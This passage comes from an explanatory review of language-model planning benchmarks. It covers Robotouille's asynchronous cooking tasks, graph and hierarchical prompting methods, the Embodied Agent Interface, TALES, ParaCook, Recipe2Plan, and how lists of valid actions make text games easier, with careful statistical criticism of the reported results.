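The asynchronous tasks are about 45% longer on average, so they would probably be harder even without delays. Other factors matter too. GPT-4o did better on the cheeseburger than on the plain hamburger, and potato soup had only one success despite having the shortest horizon in the asynchronous set. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues think the solved example explains much of this. For instance, it includes stacking cheese, a step needed only for the cheeseburger.

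### Were the successful runs efficient?

The Robotouille paper also compares the number of steps in each successful run with the optimum. Of the 47 successful runs on synchronous tasks, 26 (55.3%) were optimal, against one of the 11 (9.1%) on asynchronous tasks.

Another seven of the 11 asynchronous successes took up to 25% more steps than necessary. Waiting adds about as much in the burger example, where the slower plans take 13% and 19% more steps than the best one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues observed GPT-4o waiting during cooking in some of these runs. On synchronous tasks, the order of the work makes little difference to the number of steps, so an agent can be optimal without scheduling well.

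In about 84% of the asynchronous failures, the agent ended so far from the goal that even the best plan from there would have taken more than half as many steps as the whole task. If waiting had been the main problem, more of these runs would have ended close to a finished meal. Many got stuck on a rule of the simulated kitchen that allows only one item on a station during an action.

### Does starting the slow steps first help?

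GPT-4o succeeded in 16% of the asynchronous runs in which it put the delayed steps first and in 6% of the others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that proper prioritisation "boosts performance" because a shorter plan is more likely to fit within the step limit.

The evidence for this is weak. The two percentages correspond to 8 successes in 50 runs and 3 in 50, and the ten-point difference has a standard error of about six points. The agent also chose whether to put the slow steps first, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. GPT-4o might be more likely both to start the chicken early and to finish the sandwich in runs where it understood the recipe well. A better test would assign the order at random, for example by starting half the episodes with the chicken already on the stove.

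### Three tasks with instant cooking

In another experiment, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the cooking time to zero in the three asynchronous sandwich tasks and ran GPT-4o with ReAct again.

| Task | Instant cooking | Normal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese chicken sandwich | 50% | 20% |
| Lettuce chicken sandwich | 60% | 30% |
| Fried chicken sandwich with lettuce and tomato | 50% | 40% |

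The rerun is the clearest evidence that delay itself lowers the success rate. It changes only the delay, so the recipe is the same and the robot still has to cook the chicken on a stove or in a fryer. The two full datasets also differ in length, ingredients and the number of stations the robot has to use, any of which could explain the gap between 47% and 11%.

The samples are very small, however. Each percentage comes from ten runs, so the 10-point difference on the fried chicken sandwich amounts to a single run. Across the three tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 16 of 30 runs with instant cooking and 9 of 30 with the delay. The 23-point difference has a standard error of about 12 points, so chance could still explain it, although the success rate was lower with the delay on all three tasks. Even with instant cooking, GPT-4o failed nearly half the time, so a large part of the tasks' difficulty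 is unrelated to timing.

The experiment also can't show why delays hurt performance. GPT-4o may schedule poorly, or it may misread the state, since it sometimes assumed that any meat on a stove was already cooked. With instant cooking, that assumption becomes true as soon as the robot gives the command, so an agent could do better without ever having had a scheduling problem.

### Drawing the plan as a graph

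*Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning* (Lin, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes improving asynchronous planning by having the model write down which steps depend on which, a method called Plan Like a Graph, or PLaG. For the burger, the graph would have an arrow from "cook patty" to "stack patty" and another from "cut lettuce" to "stack lettuce", but none between cooking and cutting, which means the two can overlap. PLaG improved the models' scores on the paper's benchmark, AsyncHow, but performance still fell sharply as the tasks became more complex.

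AsyncHow consists of 1,600 written planning problems with no environment to act in. It assumes unlimited helpers, so the shortest possible time is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Robotouille's single robot can only do one thing per step, so it also has to decide what to do first.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues adapted PLaG by having GPT-4o rebuild the graph at every step. This version solved 13% of the asynchronous tasks, and ReAct solved 11%. They had expected little change, because the solved example in the ReAct prompt already describes the dependencies in words.

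Reflexion, which gives the agent a second attempt and lets it read its own notes on the failed one, brought the score to 17%. But a second attempt raises the score even without notes, as in the HarnessX results. With two independent plain ReAct attempts at each task, at least one would succeed about 19% of the time on average, so the notes had no visible benefit.

### ReCAP and the effect of a looser step limit

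*ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a prompting method for long tasks. The model writes a full list of subtasks and works on the first, breaking it down further if necessary. When that subtask ends, the program puts the rest of the list back into the prompt and the model revises it. This keeps the overall plan near the end of the prompt, so a long transcript doesn't bury it.

With GPT-4o, ReCAP solved 70% of the synchronous tasks and 53% of the asynchronous ones, while ReAct solved 38% and 24%. ReCAP is expensive, averaging 75 model calls and $7.77 per run to make a burger with lettuce, tomato and cheese.

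Zhang and colleagues allowed four times the optimal number of steps instead of 1.5 times. ReAct scored 24% on the asynchronous tasks, up from 11% in the original experiments, but 38% on the synchronous tasks, down from 47%. This pattern makes sense because a looser limit should help most where agents waste the most steps. However, the two experiments used different settings, and the synchronous drop is small enough to be chance.

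### GiG and the newer models

*Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026) reports the highest asynchronous scores. Its method, GiG (Graph-in-Graph), turns each state of the kitchen into a small graph in which the objects are points and relations such as "on top of" are links. A neural network compresses this graph into a list of 64 numbers. The program then uses the agent's actions to link these states into a larger graph.

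This gives the model three kinds of help:

- **Loop warnings.** When the kitchen returns to an earlier state, the program adds a warning to the prompt.
- **A one-step preview.** The program applies the simulator's own rules to every valid action and shows the model the results. With a three-step delay, the preview for starting a patty shows it cooking, not cooked.
- **Stored runs.** An optional memory holds 50 successful runs. When the current state closely resembles one in memory, the prompt includes what the earlier agent did next.

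These are the success rates on the asynchronous tasks:

| Model | ReAct | ReCAP | GiG | GiG with stored runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 31% | 35% | 72% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 27% | 59% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 21% | 66% | 66% |

With Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, GiG more than doubles the scores of ReAct and ReCAP even without stored runs. Adding stored runs raises its score from 72% to 82%, but this gain is less certain because it is under two standard errors. It also reflects a different kind of help, since the stored runs cover all ten types of task in other shuffled kitchens and the agent can look up how an earlier agent handled a similar state in the same recipe.

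Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception, solving 60% of the tasks with plain ReAct and only six points more with GiG. ReCAP lowers its score to 21%, although it more than doubled GPT-4o's asynchronous score in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues argue that ReCAP's nested lists are poorly suited to delays. If "fill the pot" is the current subtask, "put a bowl on the table" has to wait until the pot is full, even though the robot is idle.

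These models still fail almost all the asynchronous tasks when they write the whole plan at once. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 solved none, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 4%.

These scores can't be compared with the 2025 ones, because Li and colleagues allowed three times the optimal number of steps. On potato soup, which has a horizon of 19, GiG with Qwen3-235B solved seven kitchens out of ten and averaged 44.1 steps over all ten runs. If the three failures each used all 57 allowed steps, the successes averaged about 39, roughly twice the optimum. The original limit of 1.5 times the horizon would have stopped a run at about 28 steps. By the same calculation, the average successful run took more than 1.5 times the horizon on six of the ten tasks, so GiG's score under the original rules would probably be much lower than 72%.

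The looser limit also makes the benchmark a weaker test of asynchronous planning. In the burger example, an agent would have 48 steps for a 16-step task, enough to wait out the cooking time many times over.

The prompts differ as well. Li and colleagues gave ReAct and ReCAP the same instructions as GiG, which tell the model to check that a station is free before using it. Occupied stations were the most common problem in the 2025 asynchronous failures, so this advice alone could explain some of the improvement.

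*HaReCAP* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller and newer model than Qwen3-235B. Qwen3.5-27B solved 6% of the asynchronous tasks with ReAct and 46% with ReCAP.

In *MemPlan*, Song and Hoehndorf (2026) leave the planning to Fast Downward, the program that ALFWorld uses to track its state. A small language model only translates between the environment's sentences and the planner's symbols. In their tests on TextWorld, ALFWorld and Robotouille, the system completed more tasks than agents that relied on a language model alone and used far fewer tokens than ReAct.

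None of these papers tests the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash already solves 92% of the synchronous tasks with ReAct under the looser limit, so newer models would have little room to improve there. The longest asynchronous task, a meal of soup, burger and sandwich, is still hard. The best combination of model and method that Li and colleagues tried solved it in three of ten kitchens.

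## Which parts of planning do these environments call on?

An agent that fails to make potato soup in Robotouille may have misread the request, tried to boil an empty pot, or run out of steps while waiting for the water to boil. The success rate does not distinguish between these failures. Splitting planning into parts makes it easier to see what a benchmark measures.

Suppose a robot has to serve potato soup in a kitchen it has never seen. The table lists seven parts of the job and how much each environment tests each one.

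| Part of planning | In the soup task | ALFWorld | Robotouille |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the goal | "Serve soup" means soup in a bowl, on a table | Barely: the goals come from a few fixed templates | Yes: some recipes leave details open and others fix a strict order |
| Knowing preconditions and effects | The pot needs water before it can boil | Yes, but there are few rules | Yes, including rules that a real kitchen doesn't have |
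| Searching for hidden objects | Opening cupboards until the potato turns up | Yes: this takes up most of the steps in many games | No: the robot sees the whole kitchen |
| Ordering dependent steps | Fill the pot, boil the water, add the potato, serve | A little: most tasks are one short chain | Yes: each ingredient has its own chain, and the chains meet in one dish |
| Scheduling around delays | Fetch the bowl while the water boils | No: nothing takes time | Yes in the asynchronous set, if the step limit is tight |
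| Keeping track of state | Remember which cupboards were empty and whether the water has boiled | Yes: the text shows only what is in front of the agent | Partly: each description is complete except for the timers |
| Replanning after a failure | Clear the sink when something is in the way | A little: most mistakes cost one or two steps | Yes: the original step limit leaves little time for repairs |

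The tasks in both environments specify the finished result, so neither environment tests the harder kind of goal interpretation, working out what someone wants from a vague request such as "tidy up after dinner".

### Where GPT-4o failed in Robotouille

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's failed ReAct runs by their main cause. On the synchronous tasks, 64% of the failures came from misunderstanding the goal and 32% from misunderstanding the rules. On the asynchronous tasks, the shares were 34% and 57%.

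GPT-4o's goal failures took two forms. In 28% of the synchronous failures, it misstated the goal at the start, typically for recipes with a strict order or many ingredients. In another 36%, it began with the right goal but later lost track of it, for example by putting an ingredient in the sandwich without cutting it. The second form is hard to classify because an agent that uses a whole tomato may have forgotten that the recipe needs a cut one, or it may believe that it has already cut the tomato, which would be a failure to track state.

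Most of the rule failures involved the limit of one item per station, which alone accounts for 53% of failures on the asynchronous tasks. Those tasks use stoves, fryers and sinks as well as cutting boards, and an agent can run into the limit at each kind of station. These tasks, which were built to test scheduling, therefore tested knowledge of preconditions at least as much.

When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues added more detail about the rules to the prompt for the three asynchronous sandwich tasks, GPT-4o's failures from the one-item rule fell from eight to four, but its failures from misreading the state rose from five to seven. It solved only 12 of the 30 kitchens, up from nine, a difference that could be due to chance.

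Robotouille also counts how often an agent repeated a transition it had already made, as a rough measure of how well it recovers from mistakes. Most successful runs had no repeats. Failed asynchronous runs had many more than failed synchronous runs, with the upper quartile 56% higher. Some of that gap arises because asynchronous tasks have longer horizons and therefore higher step limits, which give a stuck agent more time to repeat itself.

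### How long are the plans?

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare Robotouille with 16 other benchmarks and list the longest plan in each, but some of the figures are step limits and others are lengths of optimal plans. Robotouille's 82 steps come from an optimal plan, as does the figure for PlanBench, a set of formal planning puzzles. According to their appendix, ALFWorld's 50 is a step limit. The 30 listed for WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, is also a limit. The figures for Robotouille and ALFWorld are therefore not directly comparable.

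ALFWorld's real horizons are much shorter. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, use 12 ALFWorld games whose walkthroughs average 5.8 steps. Counting commands gives an upper limit for the rest. The longest task type is Pick Two & Place, and in its worst case both objects and the destination are behind closed doors:

- go to the first object, open its receptacle and take the object (3 steps)
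- go to the destination, open it and put the object in (3 steps)
- go to the second object, open its receptacle and take the object (3 steps)
- go back to the destination and put the second object in (2 steps)

That is 11 steps for an agent that knows where everything is. Agents usually need more, and the trained agent that solved 131 of the 134 unseen games averaged 14.7. The extra steps go into looking for things, so they reflect search more than the length of the plan.

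### Horizon, possible orders and the cost of a mistake

A task can be difficult because it takes many steps, because those steps can be done in many orders, or because mistakes have serious consequences. It can be hard in one of these ways and easy in the others.

For the same plan length and error rate, an agent's chance of success depends on whether it can recover from mistakes. If every mistake ruins the task, an agent with a 5% error rate per step completes a 30-step plan only about 21% of the time. If a mistake just wastes two steps and the agent then tries again, it makes about 1.6 mistakes on average and finishes in about 33 steps, well within Robotouille's limit of 45.

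Agents can recover from mistakes more easily in ALFWorld than in Robotouille. Cui and colleagues classify ALFWorld as the only one of their five game collections with no dead states, which are situations where the agent can't finish the task without starting over. In Robotouille, if an agent drops the onion it needs for a sandwich into the soup, it can't get the onion back.

The number of possible orders grows quickly when a task contains independent jobs. The steps of two three-step jobs can be interleaved in 6!/(3!·3!) = 20 ways, and those of three such jobs in 1,680. A single chain of nine steps has the same horizon as the three jobs together but only one possible order. Having many possible orders makes a task hard when only a few of them are good, for example because the rest leave the robot idle while food cooks. It doesn't make Robotouille's synchronous sandwiches hard, because nearly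 all of the orders work.

Robotouille's results fit this distinction. GPT-4o did better on the 36-step cheeseburger with lettuce and tomato than on the 23-step double cheeseburger, whose layers have to go in one exact order. On the three asynchronous sandwiches, its success rate rose as the horizon grew.

The solved example in the prompt probably also affects performance. The differences between the asynchronous sandwiches are small compared with their standard errors of about 14 points, and with ten kitchens per task, the data can't separate the effect of strict ordering from that of the example. The data do show that the horizon alone predicts difficulty poorly.

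### The Embodied Agent Interface

A more direct way to find out which part fails is to test the parts one at a time. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, divide household planning into four modules and score a language model on each. The Embodied Agent Interface website illustrates them with an instruction to clean some trays, a bowl and a refrigerator with a rag and leave the rag by the sink:

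- **Goal interpretation.** The model turns the sentence into facts that must hold at the end, such as that the refrigerator is not stained. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's facts that are right with the share of the correct facts that it found.
- **Subgoal decomposition.** The model lists the states along the way: the rag is next to the sink, the tap is on, the rag is soaked, the refrigerator is open, and so on. A search program then looks for actions that connect them.
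- **Action sequencing.** The model writes the commands, and a simulator runs them.
- **Transition modelling.** The model writes the preconditions and effects of an action in PDDL. To soak the rag, for instance, the robot must be holding it next to a running tap. One score compares these rules with rules written by people, and another records whether a planning program can find a plan with them.

The benchmark tests each module with correct inputs, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the next, as it would in a complete system. *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) focuses on goal interpretation because a wrong goal affects every later step. Its method trains a model on the benchmark's output format, then teaches it to choose among its own candidate goals. This worked better than ordinary prompting.

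The tasks come from two household simulators: VirtualHome, where plans average 8.8 steps, and BEHAVIOR, where they average 14.6. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition that produced the newest scores. The table compares the percentage scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got no examples or extra training, with those of the winning team, AxisTilted2.

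| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, VirtualHome | Gemini 2.5 Pro, BEHAVIOR | Winner, VirtualHome | Winner, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | 37.8 | 85.4 | 65.4 | 99.6 |
| Subgoal decomposition | 71.3 | 59.0 | 78.7 | 97.0 |
| Action sequencing | 67.6 | 72.0 | 82.6 | 98.0 |
| Transition modelling, match with human rules | 45.1 | 58.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Transition modelling, planner finds a plan | 91.0 | 96.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 |

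Goal interpretation in VirtualHome is the weakest result for both. Li and colleagues found that models often confuse the goal with the steps toward it. When asked for the goal of having a drink, GPT-4o included an open freezer. Other errors are more debatable, such as in "serve a meal", where every model put the chicken on the table but the correct answer has it on a plate. People say "put the chicken on the table" and mean the plate too, so part of the score depends on whether the model writes down details that people leave out.

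The two transition scores need to be read together because missing preconditions make planning easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rules for VirtualHome matched the human ones only 45% of the time, but a planner found a plan with them 91% of the time. If the model omits the rule that a microwave must be open before someone can take out a mug, the planner can produce a plan that removes the mug while the door is closed. Li and colleagues warn that such a plan may fail in the actual environment.

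Some planning errors also involve preconditions. In the 2024 tests, 36% of GPT-4o's action sequences for BEHAVIOR left out a necessary step, such as opening a box before taking something from it. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did this in 6% of its sequences.

The winning team had a frontier model write answers, ran them through the competition's own evaluator and sent any errors back for correction, up to eight times. It then trained small open models on the results. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 98% on action sequencing in BEHAVIOR. A model that small is unlikely to be a better general planner than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini probably lost many points on the simulator's particular rules and formats, which training can teach. Bao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and call the problem a "human-simulator mismatch".

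The third-placed team, CtrlAct, had less success with training, which worked very well for transition modelling but helped only marginally with long plans. The team instead had the model generate many answers and picked the best, which raised its action-sequencing score from 79% to 85%.

In the four main tests, the model gets the complete starting state and answers once, so it doesn't have to search for anything, track changes through a series of observations, or recover when a command fails.

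### TALES

TALES tests these abilities with 122 text games from five existing collections. Cui and colleagues give each model 100 steps per game and a short prompt that suggests typing "help" when stuck but includes no solved examples or list of valid actions. The table shows the average score of Claude Fable 5, which scored highest overall. In games that award points along the way, the score is the share of available points earned.

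| Collection | Contents | Games | Average walkthrough | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | Generated cooking games | 10 | 13.7 steps | 100% |
| TextWorldExpress | Faster versions of TextWorld-style games | 16 | 33.1 steps | 100% |
| ALFWorld | Household errands | 12 | 5.8 steps | 100% |
| ScienceWorld | Elementary-school science tasks | 30 | 41.7 steps | 93.3% |
| Jericho | Adventure games written by people, including *Zork* | 54 | 87.2 steps | 22.8% |

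Eight of the ten best models, including GPT-5.4, solved every ALFWorld game in the set. *HarnessX* reported a success rate of only 76.9% for GPT-5.4 on the 134 unseen games, even when counting the better of two attempts. An agent with that success rate would solve 12 randomly chosen games in a row only about 4% of the time, so the longer step limit, the prompt or an easier selection of games probably contributed to the perfect score.

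Jericho's low scores are partly due to the 100-step limit. A walkthrough gets only 58.2% of the points in 100 steps, because many of the games are longer than that. Cui and colleagues therefore gave two of the newest models 500 steps per game. GPT-6 Astra rose from 24.9% to 66.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 20.0% to 57.0%. Both are still well below the 95.8% that a walkthrough reaches in 500 steps. In 29 of the 54 games, GPT-6 Astra did not reach the maximum score in any of its five runs.

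These games are also well known. On its first step in *Zork*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues think it improves on earlier models mainly by recovering from unexpected events, such as the character's death. Earlier models would start on a remembered sequence of moves and get stuck in loops after such an event, whereas GPT-6 Astra returned to the sequence and finished it. If so, a good Jericho score is stronger evidence of replanning and keeping track of state than of working out a plan from scratch.

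TALES also includes programs that search the transcripts for agents that keep repeating a command the game has already rejected, and for agents that refer to objects that don't exist or are somewhere else. The ten best models averaged between 4.4 and 9.5 of these failures per game, and the median for all 76 model configurations was 32.

There is no such program for detecting poor choices of action. An agent that opens five useless drawers may be wasting steps or exploring sensibly, depending on what it already knows, and the transcript doesn't show which. Automatic checks therefore cover rules and state much better than strategy.

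### ParaCook

The cooking benchmark *ParaCook* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) places one to three cooks in a grid kitchen with two stations of each type and gives them an order of one to four dishes. A single language model writes the whole plan for every cook in advance. A good plan has to divide the work, fill waiting times with other tasks and avoid unnecessary walking, which takes time in proportion to distance. ParaCook measures whether the order is correct and how long it takes, while Robotouille only checks whether the agent finishes within a step limit.

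| Success rate | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, plan only | 80.8% | 69.2% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, reasoning step by step | 84.2% | 77.0% | 57.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plan only | 60.0% | 55.1% | 27.1% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, plan only | 26.7% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 13.1% |

People solved every task in a subset that Zhang and colleagues gave them. On the hard tasks in this subset, GPT-5's successful plans took about 15% longer than the human ones. Its cooks also appear to walk three times as far, but every failed plan is counted as covering the maximum distance, so this figure mostly reflects the success rate. GPT-5's cooks were busy 94% of the time, compared with 87% for the human-controlled ones. The human plans finished sooner, so unavoidable waiting made up a larger share of them. The share of time that cooks are busy is therefore not a good measure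 of scheduling.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed the kitchen setting and gave the model a list of subtasks, with their durations and dependencies, to assign to workers. GPT-5 produced a valid schedule every time, and its schedules were on average only about 2% longer than the best possible ones, which a conventional solver had computed.

GPT-5 can therefore schedule well when the problem is already laid out. In the kitchen it also has to work out the subtasks from a recipe, allow for walking, and track which plates and stations are free. This suggests that a low score on an asynchronous cooking task doesn't necessarily mean poor scheduling. The Robotouille results are consistent with this, since the one-item rule was the most common cause of failure.

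### Recipe2Plan

In Robotouille's example burger, a robot that leaves the patty on the stove too long loses only time. *Recipe2Plan* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds limits on how long an agent may wait between two steps. In pour-over coffee, for example, each pour has to follow the previous one without delay, so an agent that starts another job in between may ruin the coffee.

The benchmark has 65 tasks, each of which combines two real recipes. The agent chooses an action and a time, and the environment reports what is running or rejects the action with a reason. The agent has to recognise for itself which actions, like boiling water, leave it free for other work. Wu and colleagues selected pairs of recipes in which overlapping actions as much as possible would probably break a time limit.

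With ReAct, GPT-4o completed 90.8% of the tasks when there were no time limits and 21.5% when there were. Wu and colleagues measure efficiency as the time saved by overlapping actions, divided by the total time of the actions that need no attention. With time limits, GPT-4o's efficiency was 109.5% of that of a simple scheduling program. It overlapped actions more than the program did and broke the limits as a result. In one case, it began heating oil at the start to save time, before preparing the ingredients, and the oil stayed on the heat too long.

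Some of GPT-4o's failures came from trying to finish quickly. In a version where the prompt stated all the constraints, its success rate rose from 27.7% to 49.2% when Wu and colleagues told it to ignore speed and finish without breaking any rules. The scheduling program solved all 65 tasks, but Wu and colleagues had also used it to select them, which makes its perfect score less impressive.

Newer reasoning models did better with the time limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 63.1% of tasks and GPT-5 solved 40.0%. They wrote the whole plan at once, because running them step by step was impractical. They also had all the constraints in their prompts, so their scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's.

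Both models did slightly worse without the time limits, at 58.5% and 32.3%, even though any plan that respects the limits is also valid without them. The differences are only three and five tasks out of 65, so they could be due to chance. The models may also have tried riskier overlaps when nothing in the prompt discouraged them.

GPT-4o's scores depended heavily on whether it could recover from a mistake. With all constraints in the prompt and feedback after each action, it solved 95.4% of the tasks without time limits and 27.7% of those with them. If the model tries to use an occupied oven, the environment rejects the action and the model can choose another, but if it misses a time limit, it has already failed the task and feedback can't help.

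## What changes when the agent is shown a list of valid actions?

An agent can plan a task correctly and still fail because it words a command wrongly. ALFWorld accepts "take mug 1 from countertop 1" but prints "Nothing happens" in reply to "grab the mug". Listing the valid actions in the prompt helps with the wording, but it also reveals part of the kitchen's state, which makes the task easier in other ways.

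### Three ways to issue a command

The simplest interface lets the model write anything. The software that runs the agent searches the reply for a command, usually between two markers, and passes it to the environment. An action can fail because the reply contains no command, because the environment doesn't recognise the command, or because one of the action's preconditions doesn't hold.

With a list in the prompt, the software asks the environment for the valid actions before each step and adds them to the text that the model reads. In a small kitchen, the list might be:

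```
go to cabinet 1
go to microwave 1
take knife 1 from countertop 1
take mug 1 from countertop 1
examine countertop 1
inventory
```

When the model is shown a list of valid actions, it only has to choose one. It still answers in free text, so it may not copy the action exactly.

Software can also make the choice without the model writing anything. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, built a system called TWOSOME that works this way. For each valid action a, it computes how probable the model finds that exact text as a continuation of the prompt, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

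p(a) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × …

It then divides by the total over all valid actions b, so that the results add up to 1, and draws an action with these probabilities:

P(a) = p(a) / Σ p(b)

The agent can't issue an invalid action, because the software never considers one. But long commands are at a disadvantage, since every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Tan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the logarithm of p(a) by the number of words in the command, which gives an average probability per word. Here is an example with invented probabilities, in a kitchen where the sensible move is to pick up the tomato:

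| | pick up the tomato | serve the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.064 | 0.076 |
| Chance of being chosen | 46% | 54% |
| Number of words | 4 | 3 |
| Average probability per word | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Chance of being chosen after the correction | 54% | 46% |

Dividing by the number of tokens would overcorrect, because the later pieces of a split word are almost certain once the model has produced the first. In the cooking game that Tan and colleagues used, the model usually gave "ch", the first piece of "chop", a probability of at most 20%, then gave "op" 90% or more.

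The wording of the commands still matters. A model trained on well-edited text gives "pick up the tomato" a much higher probability than "pick up tomato". Tan and colleagues also recommend repeating the names of useful objects in the observation, because models favour words that have already appeared. This helps the agent, but it also means the prompt writer partly determines which action the agent chooses.

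Scoring also requires the model's token probabilities. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) notes that these are unavailable for closed models that researchers can reach only through a company's interface.

Scoring doesn't improve the model's understanding of the rules. In one example from Tan and colleagues, a model keeps trying to put lettuce on a cutting board that already holds a tomato, in a kitchen with the same one-item rule as Robotouille's. Scoring prevents the invalid command, but the agent still has to work out that it should clear the board. Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach it steps like this.

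### What the list reveals

The line "take mug 1 from countertop 1" appears in the list only if the mug is on the countertop, the agent is standing there, and its hands are free. An agent that reads the line can tell that the action is possible without checking these preconditions or even knowing what they are. *TEXTWORLDEXPRESS* (Jansen and Côté, 2022) gives a similar example from a cooking game, where "dice the carrot" becomes available only once the agent has a carrot and a knife.

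The list can also reveal facts that the observation leaves out. In an adventure game, the entry "unlock box" shows that there is a locked box nearby. ALFWorld's lists reveal less about locations, because the observation normally names the objects in front of the agent. The agent also still has to open a closed drawer to learn what is in it, because the list doesn't include taking an object from the drawer until it is open.

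An agent shown a list of valid actions still has to plan. "Heat mug 1 with microwave 1" appears on the list only when the agent is at the microwave with the mug in its hand, so the agent has to decide to go there first. *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some steps in ALFWorld have more than 20 possible actions. An agent that picked at random from 20 actions at each step would get all seven steps of the hot-mug task right in a row about once in 20⁷ ≈ 1.3 billion attempts. An agent that composed its own commands at random would succeed far less often.

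A missing command also gives the agent information, but it is harder to interpret. If a robot in Robotouille is holding a pot at the sink and the list has no command for filling it, something is preventing that action, but the list doesn't show what. This may be why the one-item rule remained GPT-4o's most common problem on the asynchronous tasks even though the model had the list.

Listing every well-formed command, valid or not, would avoid these hints but make the list very long. With 15 objects and 25 receptacles, "take" alone has 15 × 25 = 375 combinations, and so do "put", "heat", "cool" and "clean", so the list would have at least 1,875 lines from the first step. Shridhar and colleagues tried filling in command templates like this and gave up because some situations produced thousands of commands per step. A list short enough to read has to leave out commands that wouldn't work, which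 reveals their preconditions.

### The valid-action handicap

Text-game researchers used such lists before language models became the usual agents. They called the list a "valid-action handicap", meaning an aid that makes the game easier. Jansen and Côté wrote in 2022 that nearly all agents of the time needed it.

The list of valid actions was slow to produce for old adventure games because the software had to try every combination of action and object at each step and record which ones worked. Jansen and Côté measured about one step per second for the Jericho games. Their own simulator computes the valid actions as part of the game and runs at about 32,000 steps per second from Python. Even with the list, the best agents of the time scored only about 12% on classic adventure games like *Zork*.

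In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested how much agents given a list of valid actions depended on the meaning of the text. Their agent was a small neural network that estimated the future score of each valid action and favoured the action with the highest estimate. They replaced every observation and action with a fixed code, so that "move rug" became something like 0x3a04 and two sentences that differed by one word got unrelated codes.

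The agent trained on 12 Jericho games. On average, it earned 21% of the available points with normal text and 25% with codes in place of the text. The coded version did worse on only one game, *Zork I*, and nearly doubled the score on another, *Pentari*. When the agent read the valid actions as normal text but saw only the name of its location, it earned 12%.

An agent could do well with codes because it was trained and tested on the same game, where the same action nearly always had the same result. It could memorise which code to choose in each coded situation to score points. This depended on the list, which reduced each decision to a few options that the agent could tell apart without understanding them. The memorised choices did not help when Yao and colleagues moved the agent from *Zork I* to *Zork III*, where it did no better than an agent starting from scratch. They concluded that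 researchers should test agents on unseen games and have them generate commands instead of choosing them from a list.

Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, found that adding a code to an agent that reads text helped it deal with partial observability. The code summarised the agent's location and the latest description of every room it had visited, and it raised the average score on six games from 28% to 36% of the maximum. But when they removed the part of the agent that read the text and left only codes, the score fell to 21%. Even a code for the exact hidden state of the game gave only 22%.

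Codes alone did badly because these games have a huge number of possible states. If a window is ajar in one state and open in another, the two states get unrelated codes, so the agent has to learn what to do in each from scratch. An agent that reads the text can treat them alike. The 2021 agent reduced this problem by coding the observation, the inventory and the location separately, so two situations with the same inventory still shared a code.

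Shridhar and colleagues first trained their ALFWorld agent to choose from the game engine's candidate commands. The agent quickly overfitted and scored zero when they moved it to the visual simulator. They say it hadn't learned preconditions or what objects are for, which makes sense if the list had always left out commands that wouldn't work. They then switched to an agent that writes its own commands.

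The evidence for this is limited to a short remark in an appendix about small networks trained from scratch, and the only score reported is zero. The visual simulator also has no engine to supply a list of valid actions, so the agent may have failed partly because it lost the list it depended on.

### The same model with and without a list

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison, in which Qwen2.5-7B played ALFWorld with and without a list of valid actions. The prompt without the list still described the available commands, such as "heat (object) with (receptacle)", so the agent knew the verbs and the word order but had to fill in the objects and judge which command would work. It had 64 attempts at each game, with 30 steps per attempt instead of the usual 50.

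The model succeeded in 11.5% of attempts with the list and 0.02% without it. The percentages fit ALFWorld's full set of 274 test games (140 seen and 134 unseen), which would mean three successes in 17,536 attempts without the list, all in Examine in Light games. No action took effect on 63% of steps with the list and 98% without it.

Che and colleagues don't break the failures down by cause, but the model's reasoning mentioned an object it had seen, such as "drawer 3", in 46% of steps with the list and 7.5% without it. Without the list, many of its commands probably didn't name objects in the exact form that ALFWorld requires. Because the agent hardly ever got to act, its score of 0.02% provides almost no information about planning.

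The model also compared alternative actions more often when it had the list. Che and colleagues had another language model check samples of its reasoning, and the checker found such comparisons in 7.7% of steps with the list and 1.0% without it. Even with the list, the model wasn't a good planner. It succeeded in 30% of its attempts at Pick & Place, 5% to 7% at the cleaning, heating and cooling games, and 0.15% at Pick Two & Place.

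### Training on coin flips

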